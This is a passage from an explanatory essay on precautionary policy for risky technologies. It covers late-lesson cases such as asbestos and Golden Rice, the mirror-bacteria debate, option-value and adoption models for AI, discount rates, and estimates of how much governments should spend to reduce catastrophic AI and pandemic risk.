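The European Environment Agency collected cases of late action in two reports, both titled *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. In 1965, a link with the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, and the first report cites a Dutch estimate that a ban that year would have avoided about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in costs.

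The same report covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on international limits in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The case complicates arguments both for and against precaution. Companies had introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or could catch fire, so a cautious regulator at the time would probably have welcomed them. The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the upper atmosphere intact.

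The agency mostly chose cases in which the early warnings turned out to be right. These cases show that ignoring a good warning can be disastrous, but not how many equally credible warnings were wrong. In a chapter of the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had described as needless regulation and judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu, and measures against the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In the other cases, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, governments had never regulated, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another. False alarms can still injure people. The swine flu campaign vaccinated about 45 million Americans against a pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

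Hansen and Tickner's result is a good reason to distrust the critics' lists of false alarms, but it does not mean that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules, or about 5%, are mistaken. The cases came from published complaints and interviews, not from a random sample of rules. Confirming a false alarm also requires evidence that the restricted product was safe, and a ban often prevents the use that would provide that evidence. Such cases stay in the "unsettled" group. Products that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal do not appear.

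Critics of precaution often cite Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because the rice's approval was delayed. They calculated that the delay made sense only if the Indian government believed the rice carried costs of at least $199 million a year.

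The estimate assumes the rice was available from the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover (2017), in *Disembedding Grain*, attribute much of the delay to breeding problems, because plants in field trials yielded less than ordinary rice. If they are right, approval in 2002 would have saved far fewer people than the estimate implies. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, replies that regulation slowed the breeding by making field trials difficult. Nobody has cleanly separated the two causes. The example is also unusual because critics picked a product with exceptionally large expected benefits. Most delayed products would have saved few lives or none.

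The Philippines approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021. In April 2024, its Court of Appeals revoked the permit until the developers proved that the rice was safe and met all legal requirements. This requirement is close to the Wingspread burden of proof. Sunstein would object to it because the order does nothing about the risk to children who lack vitamin A.

To compare the two errors fairly, researchers would need to follow a random sample of early warnings for decades, including those that governments ignored and those that came to nothing. No such study seems to exist, so nobody knows whether governments have more often been too cautious or too slow. The cases are better evidence of when delay does the most harm. Asbestos and CFCs did so much damage because the harm stayed hidden for years while their use grew.

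### A test case: mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

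In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror infection. Viruses and other microbes that normally kill bacteria might also fail to attack mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting many natural nutrients, but some bacteria can live on substances that have no left- or right-handed form, such as carbon dioxide. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 review, adds that a mirror bacterium could be extremely dangerous even if it produced no toxins, because it could feed on the nutrients in a body that cannot clear the infection. The review also concludes that neither secure laboratories nor countermeasures could make the risk acceptable.

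The researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Several of them were giving up a goal of their own, including Kate Adamala, who had once hoped to help create mirror life and whose team later helped to build SpudCell.

Scientists had expected mirror life to bring benefits. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) describes hopes that industry could make useful products with mirror microbes that natural viruses could not infect. Early supporters thought mirror life would be safe because it would not interact with other organisms. Mirror molecules may also make good drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly, but chemists can already make many of these molecules without a mirror cell.

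Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). The biochemist David Perrin points out in BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). He also thinks that several common antibiotics would work on mirror cells and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist, considers much of the discussion speculative because nobody knows whether mirror cells would be stable outside a laboratory (quoted in Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

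These are good reasons to doubt that disaster is certain, but they don't show that mirror bacteria would be safe. Ellington's argument is strongest for soil and seawater, where bacteria compete for food, and weaker for an infected person whose immune system cannot respond. An immune reaction to a short protein does not prove that the body could kill a whole bacterium. The evidence on antibiotics also conflicts. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports early computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics seemed likely to work.

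Researchers can investigate much of this without building the organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work.

### What has been decided since the warning

At a 2025 biotechnology conference in Asilomar, California, researchers signed a declaration that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. Several US funders refused to support work aimed at creating it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, though Charo noted that nobody could enforce one. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror Life*, which called for international guardrails to be in place well before the technology becomes possible.

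The most concrete decision came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) included the creation of mirror organisms in the gain-of-function research it will no longer fund. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not stop researchers from designing organisms purely on a computer. It also does not ban privately funded work, and doing so would need further legislation. BBC Science Focus reports that a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the sale of long stretches of mirror DNA were still proposals in July.

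Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments cannot rely on adjusting the rules as evidence arrives, because there would be few reliable early warnings and containment might be impossible once the first experiment succeeded. They want the United States to work with China on shared restraint and to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so.

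Scientists have not agreed on how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror cell. A cell needs ribosomes, the structures that assemble its proteins, so a mirror ribosome would be a major step towards a mirror cell. It could also make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody built one, but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. Even Ellington, who had doubted the danger in 2024, suggested at the National Academies workshop in September 2025 that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

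In 2015, the organisers of an international summit advised against heritable editing of human embryos until there was a "societal consensus", but never defined the term. Citing this case, Charo argues that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a disguised ban. The Asilomar declaration likewise does not define what would count as a convincing demonstration.

### Why this agreement was easier than one on AI

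All three versions of the principle support a halt to building mirror bacteria. The possible damage is irreversible, which is the kind of threat the Rio wording covers, and little would be lost by not building them. Proponents have not shown that the cells would be safe, which the Wingspread group would require them to do. The Commission's procedure allows a ban if nothing weaker would work, with a review as experimental results come in. The halt also passes Steel's test, because nobody has described a plausible way for the absence of mirror bacteria to cause a catastrophe. The versions start to give different answers for the ribosome, which has more obvious uses.

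Sebastian Oehm, who signed a later warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that he finds this debate easier than others. In his view, scientists can pursue mirror molecules, which are useful and not very dangerous, without making mirror bacteria, which are dangerous and not very useful. The benefits and dangers of general-purpose AI are seldom so easy to separate. For example, its skill at troubleshooting virology experiments can aid both beneficial research and misuse.

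Mirror life research also had very little money at stake. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two related US government grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, and could not verify how much China and the European Union had spent. AI companies have invested far more, and many people already rely on their products, while no one relies on a product that contains mirror bacteria.

Mirror life also offers less advantage than AI to whoever develops it first. It would make a poor weapon because it might kill its owner's population, although Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn that some governments might wrongly believe they could control it. AI already brings commercial and military advantages, so a company or country that holds back has reason to fear that a rival will overtake it. Adamala and others abandoned their goal of creating mirror life, while some leaders of AI companies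 have called for a slower pace but continue to build stronger models.

The definition of a mirror bacterium is also relatively clear, even if scientists disagree about the steps leading up to one. AI models become more capable gradually, and experts disagree about which abilities would make a model too dangerous to build. The two technologies are most alike in that the spread of a microbe or of a model's published weights would be hard to undo. This similarity strengthens the case for precaution in AI, but it does not reduce the benefits that would be lost through precaution.

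Agreement on mirror life may also become harder to maintain. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the biologist John Glass says he can imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life that is "completely safe" and asking the public to trust its containment. The restraint has held so far, but nobody has yet been able to build the organism or make money from it. The closest equivalent in AI may be a narrow rule, such as a ban on training models specifically to make human viruses more contagious. Most AI companies could accept that ban and lose little, whereas a limit on general capability would affect their main product.

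## When does it pay to wait, test first or slow down?

Officials considering a step they cannot undo can wait until they know more, or try it on a small scale first. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value. Its size depends on how people find out about any harm and what they lose in the meantime.

### One release, four strategies

Suppose a company wants to release an engineered organism that nobody could recall. The release is worth +100 if the organism is safe and −300 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20%. Delaying release by a year reduces its value by 10%.

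| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 | 72 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, release anyway | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
| Release one-tenth now, learn the truth from it, release the rest in a year if safe | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 100) | 66.8 |

Waiting is worth 72 points because officials can cancel the release if the news is bad. They give up a tenth of the benefit to avoid the 300-point loss. If they learn nothing during the year, they have only lost time and should have released the organism at once. If people can learn about the organism only by using it, the small trial is the best choice.

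Waiting is better than releasing now whenever the chance of harm is above about 3.2%, not just when it is 20%. If the chance is p, releasing now is worth 100 − 400p, and waiting to learn the truth is worth 90 − 90p. An analyst who considered only "release now" or "never" would approve the release at any chance below 25% and reject it above that. At 30%, this analyst would reject the release because releasing now is worth −20, even though waiting is worth 63. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid permanent bans as well as hasty releases.

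Economists have found that planners who treat the average expected outcome as certain take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for the development of natural areas, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, for a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris.

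An analyst who forgets that people will learn compares 20 for releasing now with 18 for waiting. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting by 54, to 72. The analyst can reach the right decision by subtracting this 54, the "quasi-option value", from the value of releasing now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this correction as a shadow tax on acting now. The quasi-option value is never negative, because officials can ignore information that doesn't help them. Waiting can still be the worse choice. If a year's delay removed 80% of the value, waiting would be worth only 16 even with perfect learning, and officials should release now.

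Researchers have seldom measured option value in real decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. In that study, uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests were worth to people in other countries.

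### Learning by waiting and learning by use

A delay can be worthwhile even if research gives officials imperfect information. In the example, waiting would be worth 45 points if a year of research would expose only half of all harmful organisms. A 4% chance of exposing a harmful organism would be enough to justify waiting, because a year's delay loses only 2 points if the research reveals nothing.

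How people learn matters more. Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" if it does not require the irreversible step. For example, biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down. Learning is "dependent" if only the step itself reveals the answer, as when a company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. They thought that learning about environmental harm was often independent. This description also fits mirror bacteria, since researchers can test immune responses to mirror molecules without building a mirror cell. It fits the malaria mosquito less well, because no laboratory reproduces a whole ecosystem.

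If only use will reveal the harm, officials need to know how much use is enough. The trial in the table is worth 66.8 because a tenth of the release reveals everything. Suppose instead that the chance of exposing the harm equals the share of sites in the trial, so a trial at 10% of the sites has a 10% chance. That trial is then worth only about 23. The best trial covers about half the sites and is worth about 32, less than the trial in the table because officials have to accept much more of the possible damage for a roughly 50% chance of exposing the harm.

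Trials also work badly when harm is slow to appear. If the organism's harm took ten years to appear, a ten-year trial would be worth about 27, slightly more than releasing now. If it took more than 13 years, the benefits lost by waiting would outweigh the value of what officials learned. It is a worse mistake to treat a trial that could not have detected the harm as proof of safety. With a 30% chance of harm, a one-year trial of this kind followed by a full release is worth about −18, compared with zero for a ban.

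### When delay does the damage

The OECD gives climate policy as an example where acting and waiting both have irreversible consequences. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they could not recover, but greenhouse gases build up in the meantime.

The strongest case against waiting for AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die of something, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,000. Launching it would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 95% chance of killing them, because 5% of 1,000 years is 50 years, which is more than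 40.

A pause can still make sense on this view. About 60 million people die each year, less than 1% of the world's population. If a year of safety work cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 20% to 19%, it would save about 80 million people on average, more than would die during the wait. Bostrom himself finds that the best strategy is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

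His conclusions depend on counting only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would consider extinction a far greater loss, and would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse that perspective but set it aside, and that the analysis leaves out other important factors.

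A rival that does not wait can also remove the benefit of waiting. Suppose another country may release the organism first and keep the benefit, while any harm spreads to everyone. A country that waits faces an expected loss of 60 if its rival releases first. Waiting is better than releasing now if the chance of that release is below about 39%. Above that, each country may release an organism that both would prefer to study first. The four models that follow leave out rival countries, so their results apply best where one government can control the technology or several can agree.

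### Why faster progress could call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. People learn by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

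In the main example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, then add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

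The result that a better technology should spread more slowly comes from the assumption that damage is proportional to productivity. For example, a more capable AI model would also be better at producing disinformation. The economists discount future amounts by 4% a year. At that rate, permanent damage that starts at 1 point a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 points. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is 500 points. The benefits also grow, but most of them lie far in the future, so society loses little by starting a few years late.

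If the damage is a fixed amount instead, the result reverses. Adoption should then be much faster, and a higher growth rate speeds it up further. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damage better describes many of the feared harms of AI. This is plausible for cyberattacks, but less so for harms with a natural limit, such as job losses in one profession.

The case for delay also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so those who wait get a better product later. If sales pay for the research, as they partly do at AI companies, slow adoption would also slow progress, and waiting would give up more of the technology's benefits than the model implies. The model also assumes that people learn about harms just as quickly whether the technology is used in every sector or in none. That assumption would fit poorly for a harm that appears only when millions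 of people use a product.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts. The 20% starting chance, for instance, is simply twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

The model more firmly supports the idea that private companies will adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to use the technology when it should be among the last. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can change that order, while a uniform tax only slows everyone down.

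### What changes if people learn from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different result by assuming instead that people discover AI's harms only by using it. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering the harms in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Suppose that AI brings +100 a year if harmless and −300 a year if harmful, that the chance of harm is 30%, and that the second year counts 90% as much as the first. Full adoption is worth −20 in the first year. Officials then learn whether AI is harmful and continue only if it is harmless, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. The total is 43, so they should adopt AI everywhere even though they expect a loss in the first year. Full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%, compared with 25%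 if officials could not learn from the first year. (A sign error in the formula printed in Gans's draft would change the 39% limit to 61%.)

This argument works because officials can withdraw the technology. If they cannot, they may have to live with the harm in the second year too. The table compares the best level of adoption in the first period with the best level if nobody could learn anything. "Optimists" are officials who already expect the benefits to exceed the harms.

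| How people learn | If officials can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may try some adoption |
| In the laboratory, or simply with time | No change | Optimists should slow down; no change for pessimists |

Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond to each other. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it. This is a good reason to learn from the use of ordinary AI products, but not to experiment with anything that could cause a catastrophe before officials react. With a first-year loss of 10,000 instead of 300 in the example, full adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 1.9%. The argument for speed also doesn't apply to published model weights, because nobody can recall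 them.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Most technologies reveal their harms both through use and over time, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the two kinds of learning together. In each period of the model, a company decides how far to scale up an irreversible technology, and the regulator does not know exactly how the company learns or how its interests differ from society's.

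Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology up if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows at the time. It caps the company at that level and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The economists prove that no tax or other limit in their model gives society a better result in the worst case. They also prove that, of the policies that match this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator will always want to stick to later.

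The proof assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing to take risks. If such a company stays below the cap, it has probably seen a danger that the regulator has not, and society benefits from its restraint. This reasoning fails if the company is more cautious than society. A vaccine maker that fears lawsuits might hold back a product that would save many lives, and a cap would not speed up the product's release. The regulator must also be able to measure scale and enforce the cap, and the theorem does not determine how high the cap should be.

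Slowing down can have a further benefit if people use the time to reduce the danger, for example by developing a vaccine or better methods for controlling AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds in that case. But they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 now looks premature. In their view, stronger models had not caused significant harm, and people had learned a great deal from building them.

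The second observation is good evidence that people learn about AI by scaling it up, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence against the pause. In the organism example, waiting to learn the truth was worth more than three times as much as immediate release, even though four out of five immediate releases would turn out well.

### Why a tax on harm may not be enough

Companies have their own reasons to test first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot as a way for a firm to learn how AI works in its own organisation before it pays for full deployment. A firm that only waits doesn't learn this. But a pilot that shows whether AI is profitable may not reveal harm to outsiders.

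The usual economic remedy is to make the company pay for that harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

In the organism example, suppose the company earns 100 from a full release and a harmful organism costs other people 400, for a net loss of 300. The regulator charges the company for whatever harm occurs. If the company shared the regulator's estimate of a 20% chance of harm, it would run the one-tenth trial, because it would face the same expected values as society. A company that puts the chance at 1% expects 96 from releasing now and about 90 from testing first, so it releases now. By the regulator's estimate, releasing now is worth 20 to society, compared with 66.8 for running the trial first.

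The regulator could raise the charge to offset the company's optimism. To make this company test first, it would have to charge more than 1,090 for a harm of 400. But the regulator cannot observe what the company believes. If it asks, and charges pessimistic companies less, the company has a reason to exaggerate its worries.

Bankruptcy makes the problem worse. If the company can lose no more than the revenue it has earned, it expects 80 from releasing now and about 73 from testing first, even if it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

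Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy in two stages:

1. The regulator allows full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, including harms to outsiders. Otherwise, it requires a test on a limited number of users.
2. It uses the results to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

The regulator does not have to know what the developer believes, because even the most optimistic company cannot exceed the limit. Some developers already restrict releases voluntarily. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

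The policy works only if the regulator can withdraw the product. The economists treat irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no weight, so the regulator either permits or forbids it. This treatment leaves out the one-tenth trial of the organism, which is irreversible but still valuable because officials can hold back the other nine-tenths.

The model also assumes that short-run harms match long-run harms on average, so early results are as likely to exaggerate a harm as to understate it. This assumption fails for harms that build up slowly. If people gradually lose skills because they rely on AI, a short test will consistently understate the harm, and the regulator may approve the product as a result.

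The economists judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. A compulsory trial leaves society about 6 points worse off if the optimistic company is right about the organism, and about 47 points better off if the regulator is right. On these numbers, an outsider who does not know whom to believe should favour the trial unless they are at least 88% sure that the company is right.

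## How should harms in later decades count?

The calculations in the previous section mostly compared gains and losses a few years apart. Some of the harms people fear from synthetic biology and AI would come much later, and officials have to decide how much weight to give those harms against losses people bear today.

Economists compare future costs and benefits with present ones by using a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce future amounts for each year of delay. Suppose a decision now will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At 1% a year, that damage counts as $1 trillion ÷ 1.01^100, or about $370 billion today. At 3% it counts as $52 billion, and at 7% as only $1.2 billion. A government using 1% would therefore be willing to spend $300 billion to prevent the damage, while one using 7% would refuse to spend $2 billion.

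### Discounting money and discounting lives

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) breaks the British government's old discount rate of 3.5% into three parts. The largest, 2%, reflected an expectation that people would become about 2% richer each year, so an extra pound would matter less to them. Another 1% allowed for catastrophes and similar risks. The last 0.5% was "pure time preference", which gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later.

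A government could also invest the money instead. At 3% a year, $52 billion would grow to $1 trillion in a century, which could pay for the damage. But this works only if nobody draws on the fund for 100 years, and no fund can compensate people who have died.

Neither growth nor investment makes a death in 2126 less bad than a death today. Frank Ramsey, the mathematician behind the standard formula for discount rates, thought it indefensible to care less about people's well-being just because they live later. Defenders of this practice, called pure time preference, reply that governments act for voters, who care more about themselves and their children than about strangers a century away. They also argue that if everyone's well-being counted equally whenever they lived, small benefits to every future generation could justify almost any sacrifice by the present one.

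If officials applied a 3% annual discount rate directly to lives, preventing one death today would count as much as preventing 19 deaths 100 years from now. At 0.5%, a rate that reflects only pure time preference, the figure would be 1.6 deaths. Freeman and Groom suggest converting health into money first and letting its value rise as people grow richer. If that value rises by 2% a year, preventing one death today counts as much as preventing about 2.7 deaths 100 years from now, even at a 3% discount rate.

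The growth argument also weakens if a catastrophe could leave later generations poorer. Nobody knows how fast economies will grow over a century, and this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the $1 trillion of damage has an average present value of about $185 billion, the same as at a single rate of 1.7%. Using the average of the two rates, 4%, would give only $20 billion.

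### What the US and British governments do

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, a 2003 White House guide under which they should show results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 3% rate is based on how people trade present against future consumption, and the 7% rate is based on the return on private capital. Agencies can add a lower rate as a further test when a rule affects later generations.

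In 2023, the Biden administration replaced both discount rates with 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects more than 140 years away, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office withdrew the 2023 version of the circular in February 2025 and restored the old one. President Trump had ordered the change. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* objects that economists and philosophers widely support the 2% rate.

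Britain has moved the other way. In its autumn 2026 Budget, the government cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% and promised a review every five years, according to the University of York (2026). Freeman and Groom, whose review led to the cut, also recommended lower rates after 30 and 75 years. They recommended a starting rate of 1.5% for projects that act as insurance for society, such as pandemic preparedness. These projects bring the largest benefits when people are poorest and need help most.

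| Rule | Present value of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|
| US, 7% | $1.2 billion |
| US, 3% | $52 billion |
| Britain, old schedule | $51 billion |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary project | $78 billion |
| Freeman and Groom, insurance project | $339 billion |

Classifying a project as insurance multiplies the present value of its distant benefits by more than four. Freeman and Groom advise against using any standard discount rate for projects large enough to change the growth of the whole economy. Advanced AI might well do that, so officials would have to model its effects on people's welfare directly.

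### What would it be worth to remove a 1% risk?

To compare a disaster with the cost of preventing it, officials also need to put a monetary value on lives. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra wages paid in dangerous jobs.

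Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this value to the possibility that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's US economic output (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. This is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk, so a programme that removed half of it would be worth half as much.

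Jones then built a model to find the best level of spending. In the main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
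| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

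These results look too high even if one accepts Jones's value of life. In the main case, ten years of spending costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The equations in the March 2025 draft appear to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. If they included ten years in both, the best level of spending in the main case would be zero, and 15.8% would be right for an initial risk of about 10%.

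The simple $100,000 calculation does not have this problem, but it does not show how well the spending would work. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs about $850 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. Jones assumes in the main case that the first 1% would lower the risk by about 0.0035 points. Nobody has measured the real figure, and early safety research could be far more effective than Jones assumes.

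In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari also questions the assumption about effectiveness and argues that Jones's comparison with Covid-19 is weak. The pandemic was clearly killing people, and the cost of limiting economic activity was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what governments would buy. Surveys of AI experts may also give biased estimates of the risk, partly because of how they frame the questions.

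He also points out that the model treats safety spending as separate from AI development, although many safety proposals would affect how companies develop AI. He adds that it uses one probability and one decision, while officials could consider a range of probabilities and change course as they learn. An official who planned for the highest plausible risk might spend more than Jones recommends, and one who expected better evidence soon might spend less at first.

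### The case that doesn't depend on distant generations

Some philosophers argue that the main reason to prevent catastrophes is that extinction would stop vast numbers of future people from living good lives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument. If the loss of those lives outweighed almost everything else, people alive today would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters would refuse.

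In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their proposed programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.

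1. They assume that the programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrived after ten years, a 7% discount rate would reduce it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

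About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The discount rate matters much less here than it did for damage a century away, because discounting at 7% for ten years only halves the benefit.

The first step is the weak point because it rests on judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point reduction as a low bar and consider 0.5 points a better estimate, but both figures are judgements. The programme would fail their test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They also assume more than ten times as much protection per dollar as Jones's main case does for the first dollars spent. This difference explains why their programme passes while Jones's main case, with consistent accounting, does not.

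Their case is stronger for pandemics because they can draw on past events. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the projected cost of the pandemic measures. Officials could accept this argument without having a view on human extinction.

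People who care about the distant future want some measures that cost-benefit analysis would not justify. For example, refuges that help survivors rebuild civilisation would do little for most people alive now. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these refuges only as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

### Who decides about a mosquito that crosses borders?

Many later harms have no agreed price. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) tells British officials that a benefit-cost ratio alone is not enough to judge a project, and that they must also consider effects nobody can price and who gains or loses. A project whose costs exceed its measured benefits may still be worthwhile, but it should face rigorous scrutiny. Without that scrutiny, officials could defend almost any project by pointing to benefits nobody can measure.

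The malaria mosquito shows how difficult this can be. It would carry a gene drive, a piece of DNA that copies itself, so it can spread even if it harms the species. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive sterilizing females had wiped out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations.

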